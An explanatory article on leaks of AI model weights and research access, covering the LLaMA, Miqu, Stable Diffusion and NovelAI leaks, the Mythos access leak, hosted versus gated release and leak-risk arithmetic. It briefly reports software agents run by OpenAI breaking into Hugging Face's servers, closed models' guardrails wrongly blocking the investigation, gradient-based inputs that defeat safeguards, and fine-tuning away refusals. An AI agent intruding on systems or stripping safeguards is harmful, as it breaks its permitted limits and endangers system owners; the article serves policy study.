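# Leaks of AI model weights and the sharing of research between AI labs and academics

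## What model weights are and how labs share them with academics

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, or AI labs, sometimes let university researchers study the inner workings of those models, and sometimes send them a copy of a model in the form of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Some of these files have reached people the lab never approved. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a text-generating model, to academics and others case by case, and a week later they were on a public file-sharing network, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues recount in *Democratising AI* (2023). Such leaks may affect how much labs share afterwards and on what terms, and so how much outsiders can learn about the models.

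### What a copy of the weights allows

Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass signals to one another through connections. A weight is, roughly, the strength of one connection. During training, software runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the output comes closer to the desired one. A large model ends up with billions of weights, stored as numbers in a file, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. The weights are expensive to produce, but copying the file costs next to nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

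Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware or a rented server, without an account at the lab. They can also change it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions fine-tuning (further training on data they choose), pruning (removing parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine). A hospital with a copy can use the model without sending patient records to anyone. But the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in the weights, and further training can remove it.

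In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control every interaction a customer has with the helper, while others let the customer take it home. Running a model without the lab's safeguards also has legitimate uses. When software agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face investigated using models with public weights, after the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the work by misclassifying it as an attack.

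A lab cannot take back a copy of a model's weights. While the model runs only on the lab's own machines, the lab can block a user or correct a flaw for everyone at once, but it can do neither once copies are in circulation. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can post them somewhere else. The lab also can no longer see how people use the model. Kapoor and colleagues point to a partial exception: companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they are running, so a developer can ask them to watch for abuse. That does not help with a copy on a private computer.

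All of this holds whether the lab published the weights or somebody leaked them. But a lab that plans to publish can remove dangerous material from the training data and test how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. If the lab never meant to release the weights, it may have done neither, and its model is probably more capable too.

### What else a lab can share

Labs can also share things other than weights, and some research needs those more. The most familiar is the scientific paper, which can reveal more than its authors intend. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a technique for copying artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, a public image model, and released the result.

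Labs may also share the code that trains or runs a model, the training data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers have to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it amplifies biases in the data, so the weights alone are not enough. Researchers also need the data to check whether it included the questions in a test, because a high score means little if it did.

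Labs can also share the results of their internal evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a range from a yes-or-no statement to full reports with transcripts. As an example of the least detailed kind, OpenAI once attested to METR, an organisation that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

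A lab can also give academics credits that pay for queries to its models, time on its computers, or staff time. Coordinating researchers can help a good deal too. Hugging Face organised more than 1,000 volunteers over a year, with French government funding, to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

### From closed models to open weights

Bengio and colleagues describe model release as a scale from fully closed to fully open, and Seger and colleagues place gated and hosted access in the middle.

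| Arrangement | What an outside researcher can do | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | The lab | Google's Flamingo |
| Public app or programming interface (API) | Send queries; sometimes fine-tune through the lab's own service | The lab | Midjourney v7, Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Hosted access for research | Run agreed experiments, which may reach the model's internals | The lab or a trusted third party | A visit to test a model on the lab's premises |
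| Gated release | Download a copy after applying and accepting the terms | The lab and every approved applicant | LLaMA in 2023 |
| Open weights | Download a copy | Anyone | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Open weights with data and code | Download a copy and examine how the developer made it | Anyone | BLOOM |

For leaks, the line that matters runs between hosted access and gated release. Under hosted access the researcher comes to the model, in person or over a network, and the file stays where it is. Under gated release the file travels, usually with a research licence: terms that permit study but forbid commercial use and passing the weights on. (Some writers, Bengio and colleagues among them, use "hosted access" more narrowly, for models that people can reach only through an app.)

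Journalists often confuse open weights with open source. Open-source software comes with few conditions on its use. Meta's Llama models have open weights, but they carry a restrictive licence and come without the training code, so most specialists do not count them as open source.

### How far inside a researcher can see

Researchers describe levels of access to a model with terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that much later work has followed.

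With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For example, they could send it 500 dangerous requests and count how many it refuses.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who only reads outputs will probably miss it, but a tester who also sees the probabilities can estimate how likely that answer was without running the model thousands of times.

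White-box access is full access to a model's weights, its activations (the signals inside the network as it processes a particular input) and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. A researcher can use the gradients to find an input that defeats the model's safeguards, instead of guessing.

Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for the surrounding material such as code, data and documentation.

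Papers define "grey-box" and "white-box" access differently, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserve white-box for cases where the researcher also sets the mathematical goal of the training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having the logs and instructions of a deployed system but none of the model's internals, which is the access a business has when it uses another company's model.

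Researchers can do white-box work without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a researcher runs whatever analysis they like on the model through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. This is technically a form of grey-box access, but it permits nearly every technique that full access does. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can still work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, and that activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even weights.

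Most outsiders get much less than this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often have only black-box access to the most advanced systems, and the developer decides who gets it. They also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

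### Five things that people call a leak

News reports use the word "leak" for at least five different events, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about another.

A recipient who has permission to hold the weights may pass them on, and better security at the lab would not prevent this. The lab has to choose recipients carefully and bind them by contract. It can also put a fingerprint in each copy, a hidden mark unique to each recipient that shows whose copy leaked.

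An intruder or a dishonest employee may steal the weights. Contracts with universities don't address this risk, which calls for secure hardware, software and buildings, and for staff vetting. In their survey, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because a competent thief would not announce the theft, and they also doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Theft and onward sharing both result in a weight leak, the release of weights to people whom the developer did not authorise.

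In an access leak, by contrast, unauthorised people use a model that stays on the machines of the developer or a partner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report of one case. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private chat group reportedly reached it on the day it was announced, partly through one member's work for an Anthropic contractor and partly by guessing where the model was. Despite the headline, the report describes people using the model, not copying it. A developer that notices an access leak can end it by closing accounts and changing passwords. This group reportedly still had access when the story appeared, about two weeks after the announcement.

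A leak can expose documents or code without exposing the model itself. Anthropic, for example, had earlier revealed details of Mythos by leaving them in a database that anyone could read. After a leak like this, the lab can fix the security flaw and change whatever the documents exposed, such as a password or the design of a safety filter. Competitors will keep what they have learned, but they cannot run the model.

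Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so it doesn't require a copy of the weights. Labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it becomes contentious when a rival does it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, but three US security agencies issued a similar warning in September, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, because it relies on the model's ordinary answers. The lab has to look for suspicious patterns in the traffic and check who its customers are, which directly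 affects universities. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes because they are among the routes that fraudulent users exploit most.

### Why academics ask and labs hesitate

Academics want access partly to check what labs claim. A company that tests its own model can choose which results to publish, and outsiders who can only chat with the model can't easily contradict it. Academics also find flaws that the lab's staff missed, because they use different methods and suspect different problems. They also build on the models, for instance by adapting them to languages that the developer neglected. Replication is a particular worry because labs regularly retire models that they host, after which nobody can repeat published experiments on them. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety filters can prevent some kinds of research entirely.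 One team needed a model without these filters to simulate human behaviour, including abuse.

Labs worry first about misuse. That argument depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse in early 2024 and found that most past studies had not properly assessed marginal risk. Models have become far more capable since then, so their finding is a poor guide to how large the risk is now. Bengio and colleagues also caution that a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds little.

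Competition also discourages labs from sharing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes labs' growing reticence about their data and designs to their wish to stay ahead of rivals. An evaluator who works for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information, and expect that technical and legal safeguards can contain most of the risk. But those safeguards take staff time that a lab may not have to spare.

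If someone alters an open-weight model and uses it to cause harm, it remains unclear whether the person who altered it, the developer, or both should be liable.

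## The leaks so far: who let the models out and how the labs responded

Only a handful of AI models are publicly known to have leaked online. The LLaMA leak of 2023 is the best documented. People often cite it as a warning against giving weights to academics, although nobody has publicly shown that an academic was responsible.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers had the resources to train and run large language models, and that this was holding back work on bias, toxic language and misinformation. It offered copies under a noncommercial research licence and decided on applications case by case. University researchers and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply.

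About a week later, a user called llamanon posted a torrent of the smallest and largest models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so no single site has to host it. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to the Friday. Somebody then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". It put the torrent beside a link to Meta's application form, as a joke that nobody needed to apply any more.

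The leaker had mistakenly left the download link that Meta had sent them in one of the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn (2023), described the mistake in an interview with The Verge and later published the transcript. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, and Presser found the link while looking through the files that had already arrived. It still worked, so Presser used it to download the models straight from Meta's servers and told everyone else about it. Meta shut the link off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes putting a copy on Cloudflare, a hosting service that did not charge for downloads, and assumes that thousands of people got the model that way.

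Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta. Meta probably generated a separate link for each approved applicant, so it could find the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its records. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker left in a unique code meant for tracking leakers, which was probably the same link. If Meta identified the person, it has not named them publicly.

The files soon spread beyond experts. According to Analytics India Magazine, even the smallest model at first needed almost 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. Over the weekend, people got LLaMA running on a single consumer card, and one person ran the smallest version on an ordinary desktop processor. Many early users complained that the model wrote badly. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, changed them, and found the output close to GPT-3's, then one of OpenAI's best-known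 models.

On Monday 6 March, Meta said it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers, as Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. In a longer version of the statement, given to Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and conceded only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That description is odd if Presser is right that the leaker had been approved. Meta also asked GitHub to take down at least one copy on copyright grounds.

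Chris Meserole, who then directed AI research at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. The licence did put university researchers who respected it at a disadvantage, since they still had to wait for Meta's approval while a spammer could use the leaked copy immediately.

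### The senators' letter

Three months later, two members of the U.S. Senate (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, were the senior members of a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June they sent him nine questions and asked for answers by 15 June.

The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks when they first used it. They pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success, which suggests they doubted how much Meta regretted the leak. They mainly alleged that Meta "should have known" the model would spread, yet appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk before releasing it.

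They also accused Meta of doing little to stop LLaMA from helping criminals. As an example, they said that LLaMA had written a note in which someone pretends to be the reader's son and asks for money, a request ChatGPT refused. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was the kind of raw text predictor that developers use to build such products.

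The criticism that Meta should have expected the leak is stronger. Meta was sending complete copies to people at many institutions, and an image model that its developer had offered to researchers had appeared on 4chan the previous summer. If Meta did give each applicant a separate link, it had presumably considered leaks, but such a link could at best help identify a leaker afterwards.

Several of the senators' questions were about how Meta shared models with researchers. They asked how many people Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to stop them from passing the model on, and whether the leak had changed its sharing policies. They also asked whether Meta had considered hosted access, in which researchers would use the model through an API or in a restricted environment on Meta's own machines. The senators acknowledged that a full copy allows research that closed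 systems do not readily permit.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but that week he told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, defended the release, noting that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models and that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model. On this view, the leak had made little difference to which models people could get. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was more worried about the letter than about the leak. He thought legislators could discourage companies from releasing models by writing to them, without passing any law.

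### Miqu

Mistral, a French AI company, treated the leak of one of its models almost as a joke. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People soon suspected that it came from Mistral, partly because it came with instructions to use the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized", since the files held a compressed version of the weights.

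Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X, VentureBeat reported. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, but did not name the employee or the customer. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly give a model to a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark.

Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. He did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The discussion, still online as Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, is a pull request, so Mensch was in effect proposing an edit to the leaker's page to credit Mistral. Most people who replied were delighted, and many asked Mistral to publish the uncompressed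 weights as well. One user was furious with the others, calling Miqu a stolen model and arguing that Mistral might have had good reasons to hold back an early version, such as unfixed flaws. The user added that this sense of entitlement drives people away from open-source work.

Mistral had reason to be relaxed about the leak. Mensch described Miqu as an old model and said the company had made good progress since. LLaMA, by contrast, was a week old when it leaked. Mistral also published the weights of some of its models already, so the leak did not undermine any claim that its models were too dangerous to release.

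The copy Mistral gave the customer was compressed, but it still performed well. The Decoder reports that in early tests by users, Miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best published model, and that on one test only GPT-4 scored higher. Users also converted the files back to a less compressed format. This does not recover the precision lost in compression, but one of them pointed out that people could train the converted model further.

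### Two image models in 2022

Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. Image generators from two smaller companies had leaked the year before.

In August 2022, Stability AI began to release Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that researchers would get the weights first, through Hugging Face, and that a public release would follow soon. 80 Level, a site for digital artists, reported that the developers were at first giving copies only on request and for academic research, to guard against misuse. The weights reached 4chan before the public release, and users there made pornographic images of celebrities with the model. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August but lists only one news report, so the date may not be exact.

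Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022). The company published the model anyway on 22 August, according to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022). If the leak and release dates are both right, 4chan users had the model five days before the public did. The public version came with a filter for offensive images, but users could switch it off, so the leak probably added little to what people could do a week later.

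Of the recorded leaks, Stable Diffusion's comes closest to being a leak from academia, because its developers said they were giving copies to academic researchers. But nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The file could also have come from Stability AI, the company Runway or LMU Munich, where people had worked on the model, or from Hugging Face, which hosted the weights.

NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures, did not share its model with researchers. Its developer, Anlatan (2022), complained to GitHub that November about a user who was distributing its model and code. Anlatan said the original code was in a private repository that the user had no permission to access. It had caught the same user once before. It asked GitHub to remove the user's material and 23 copies that other accounts had made of it.

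This looks like theft, though the notice is only one company's account and leaves out how the files first got out. The user Anlatan reported may only have passed on files that someone else had taken. Bengio and colleagues seem not to have counted it as a confirmed theft of weights. In any case, better vetting of academics could not have prevented it.

### Mythos, and how little is known about theft

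Like the Miqu leak, the access leak of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 began with someone who worked for a company that the lab dealt with.

The group that got in belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord where people look for unreleased AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group guessed where Mythos was partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), the group got in on 7 April and said it could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The member who worked for the contractor gave Bloomberg a live demonstration and, according to Gizmodo, said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. ETV Bharat, however, reports that the group avoided cybersecurity tasks so as not to be noticed.

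Anthropic said it was investigating. Davies reports in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* that the company had no evidence that the group had affected Anthropic's own systems or gone beyond the contractor's. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the breach and estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use Mythos. A university lab where ten members have signed for a model gives far fewer people access, though its security may also be weaker.

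Companies have also had code leak without the model itself. After Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in 2026, it had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. One programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept it available, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, was hacked in November 2025. It told reporters that the intruder had mainly obtained old source code, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

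In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights illegally, and about the companies' defences. Khanna, whose district covers Silicon Valley, warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model. Alper noted in a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of such theft are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies.

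Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Meta why it trusted so many researchers with its model, whereas Khanna asked about intruders. A lab could answer all of Khanna's questions without mentioning a university. The known cases may also be misleading about how weights get out. All four weight leaks described here became known because somebody put the files, or links to them, on a public website. A leak in which a researcher quietly passed a copy to a friend would not be among them.

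### Who the leakers were

| Case | Route out | Type of recipient | Time to leak | Leaker identified? | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Unknown; the weights appeared on 4chan | Academic researchers had access on request, but the leaker may have been someone else | About five days before the public release | No | The chief executive called it "unfortunate"; the public release went ahead |
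| NovelAI, 2022 | Apparently theft; the code came from a private repository | None | Unknown | Anlatan reported an account that shared the files, whose owner may not have taken them | Copyright complaint to GitHub |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Torrent on 4chan, apparently from an approved applicant | Academia, government, civil society or industry | Six or seven days after the announcement | Not publicly, though Meta could probably trace the download link | Meta shut off the link, asked for takedowns and kept sharing with researchers |
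| Miqu, January 2024 | Post on Hugging Face | Employee of a business customer | Unknown | Mensch said whom the person worked for only in general terms | Mild public confirmation and a request for credit |
| Mythos, April 2026 (access only) | A contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | Worker at a contractor | Same day as the announcement | Not publicly | Investigation |

None of these five leaks can be traced to an academic. Academics might have been responsible for the LLaMA and Stable Diffusion leaks, because they were among the people with copies. The Miqu and Mythos leaks came through business partners.

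This does not show that academics are safer recipients than companies. To compare them, we would need to know how many copies each group received and how many leaked. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, but that figure would have covered only one model.

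## Two views that leave control with the lab: hosted access and vetted copies

A lab that wants outsiders to study a model, but doesn't want to release it to the public, can let researchers work with the weights on systems it controls or send copies to researchers it has vetted. Supporters of the first option, hosted access, say the lab should never send out the weights. Supporters of the second, gated release, reply that other sciences have long trusted vetted people with sensitive material and that AI labs can do the same. For example, UK Biobank, a British health study, for years let approved scientists download its volunteers' data.

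### The case for keeping the weights in one place

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a file of model weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which on the right computer can finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A lab can let people use the tool without giving them the information, an approach Shevlane calls structured access. The lab has to limit who may use the model and for what, and protect against users getting round those limits by altering or rebuilding the model.

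Suppose a lab does not want anyone to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data. It could instead turn away users who plan to use the model that way, but this only works while the lab holds the weights.

Labs have sometimes compromised by releasing only part of a system. Shevlane thinks this works badly for tools, because there is "no sweet spot where the user knows enough to achieve only the beneficial ends". Researchers at Microsoft, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the whole chatbot.

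Shevlane adds that a lab cannot be sure recipients will keep information to themselves. LLaMA leaked a little over a year later, apparently because a recipient shared it.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people who want to exploit a flaw in a downloadable model have every reason not to install the developer's corrected version. The paper is about open weights, but the same problem arises when a gated model leaks. Seger and colleagues expect that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and recommend giving researchers and auditors structured access to those instead.

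RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, gave similar advice on computer security grounds. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It advised labs to gather all copies of their weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Leading models fill terabytes of storage, which makes it easier to notice or stop someone copying one. Most people who work with the weights do not need to read the whole file, so labs can give them an interface that resists copying. RAND thought labs could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority.

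RAND was writing about theft, not universities, and did not say which models need this much protection. Still, a lab can hardly follow its advice while sending copies to dozens of campuses, where the lab doesn't control the computers or who has the password.

Two years later RAND extended the work from weights to the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found these techniques much harder to guard than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Someone who holds the weights can work out some of the techniques from them, which is another reason not to send copies to academics. But a researcher who visits the lab to use a model there may also learn some of them by talking to staff. At the stricter levels of security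 the report describes, a lab might restrict its own researchers' travel and communication, and so could share less with academics even if none of its files had ever leaked.

### What labs offer academics now

At present, hosted access for academics mostly means free or cheap use of the same models that paying customers get.

| Offer | Who it is for | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programme of July 2026 | 100,000 academics in science, mathematics and engineering, through 2027 | A year's use of its most advanced models, roughly equal to a $200-a-month account |
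| OpenAI's researcher credits | People studying the safety and social effects of AI | Up to $1,000 of queries, to use within 12 months |
| Anthropic's safety research credits | People working on AI safety topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Usually $1,000 of queries |
| Anthropic's seats for scientists, August 2026 | Research groups at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes, with 10,000 seats at first | A year's use, free or at $15 a month for five times as much |
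| Anthropic's AI for Science credits | Researchers in any scientific field | Up to $50,000 of queries per project |

The OpenAI programme is by far the largest. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, each participant can also invite four collaborators from the same institution, and OpenAI will not train on their data. At list price, 100,000 such accounts would cost $240 million for the year, though providing them presumably costs OpenAI less.

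None of these offers includes the weights. Axios points out that OpenAI designed its programme for people who do science with AI, and that the programme does not address a central request from people who study AI itself, which is for access to the weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse.

The mismatch is clearest in OpenAI's older credit scheme, which invites proposals on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and asks applicants how OpenAI's models work "mechanistically". But the credits only pay for queries, so researchers would have to answer that question mostly from the models' outputs. Anthropic's safety credits have the same limit. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) explains that the credits cover only its standard models, that the company does not offer fine-tuning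 through its own API, and that it reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners.

Shevlane suggested going further than the current programmes do. For example, a lab could let academics run interpretability tests remotely on a private model, so that they learn how it works without being able to copy it. Labs could host much deeper research than they do now, so the limited scope of current programmes is a poor argument against hosted access in general.

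The programmes do show one advantage of hosting, which is that a lab can set different limits for different people. Anthropic restricts biologists and chemists to its Opus models for now, because its stronger Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. It is also working with the US government on a scheme to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants. A lab could not enforce distinctions like these among people who had their own copies.

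Hosted access can leak too, as it did with Mythos, but a lab can then close the accounts.

### Can a lab choose its own critics?

A lab that controls access can cut off users it finds inconvenient as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic reserves the right to reject applications for its safety credits for any reason and does not explain rejections, partly because it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) lets the company decide who is eligible at its sole discretion and end the offer at any time, although groups that already have the special price normally keep it for the rest of their year. These terms are ordinary for something free, and they are not evidence that Anthropic has turned anyone away for being critical. But if it did reject a critic for that reason, the critic would have no way to find out.

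The rules on testing safeguards probably matter more. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a crime has to ask it to, and such requests can get an account suspended. Both companies apply their usage policies to researchers who receive their credits. Researchers who think OpenAI suspended them by mistake can appeal. At Anthropic, a researcher who works closely with an employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and everyone else can apply to a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Permission to attack Anthropic's models is therefore harder to get for researchers who don't work closely with its staff.

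A lab can only partly choose its critics this way, because anyone in a supported country can buy access to the public models without applying to a research programme. A lab can also unintentionally end a study by retiring the model, though Anthropic will sell researchers access to certain retired models in special cases.

Shevlane's own answer is that the lab could hand decisions about access to somebody else, or governments could regulate them. Either would meet the objection, but neither company has handed over these decisions in the programmes described here, and a lab that values hosted access for the control it brings has little reason to do so voluntarily.

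### The case for trusting researchers with copies

A researcher with a copy of the model avoids most of these problems. The lab cannot suspend the researcher's account, retire the model or see the experiments, and the researcher can alter the model in ways the lab did not anticipate. Meta, however, shared LLaMA because few researchers could afford to train and run such a model themselves.

OpenAI has sent the weights of its best models to a government laboratory, though it does not send them to academics. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3. Los Alamos National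 Laboratory (2025) reported that by late August o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, for researchers there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

The arrangement has lasted. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced a broader agreement with the department, which oversees the laboratories. In 2026, after a year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that use of the models on Venado had increased.

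This is good evidence that a leading lab will give a copy to a recipient that can guard it as closely as a nuclear secret. It is weaker evidence for sending copies to academics, because few universities could offer anything like that security. The scientists at Los Alamos also did not get the kind of access AI researchers ask for. Although the laboratory holds the file, its scientists have something close to black-box access. Vox reports that they use the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses a chatbot, for work such as simulating how an ageing weapon would behave.

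Researchers can also lose access to a copy if someone else controls the machine it runs on. Venado at first served many kinds of science, but its move to the secure network cut off a number of projects that were under way. Los Alamos plans two new supercomputers, one of them for less secret research, but they will not be fully running until 2027 and 2028, according to Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

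The same three laboratories also exchange weights among themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how they trained a joint model on secret data that none of them can easily share. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data, then software averages the three sets of weights and returns the result to all three for another round. A single memorandum covers how they handle the data and transfer the weights. This is gated release under about the easiest conditions possible, because the three recipients belong to one government and already guard each other's secrets.

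### How the risk grows with the number of copies

How many researchers could a lab trust with copies before a leak became likely? Suppose that each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and that what one recipient does tells us nothing about the others. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.995 multiplied by itself once for each recipient. For a yearly leak probability *p* and *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is therefore

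1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 20 recipients this comes to about 10% a year, and with 500 to about 92%. The 0.5% is illustrative, since nobody has published a real leak rate for AI models. Even if the real rate is different, a lab that gives copies to enough people can expect a leak, although each of them is very reliable. The risk also grows over time. If 20 recipients keep their copies for five years, the chance of a leak is about 39%, the same as for 100 recipients in one year.

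The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful, because recipients have a lot in common. Many universities use the same software, so one security flaw could expose several copies at once. If leaks cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate, because more of them happen in years when the model has already leaked.

Not knowing the true rate has a similar effect. Suppose the lab thinks all recipients have the same chance of leaking, and that this chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The average is still 0.5%.

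| Recipients | Chance of a leak in a year if the rate is 0.5% | Chance if the rate is either 0.1% or 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 39% | 35% |
| 500 | 92% | 69% |

So 92% is probably too high for a group of 500 with that average rate, while the figure for a group of 20 hardly changes. A lab would not want to take even a 69% risk with a dangerous model.

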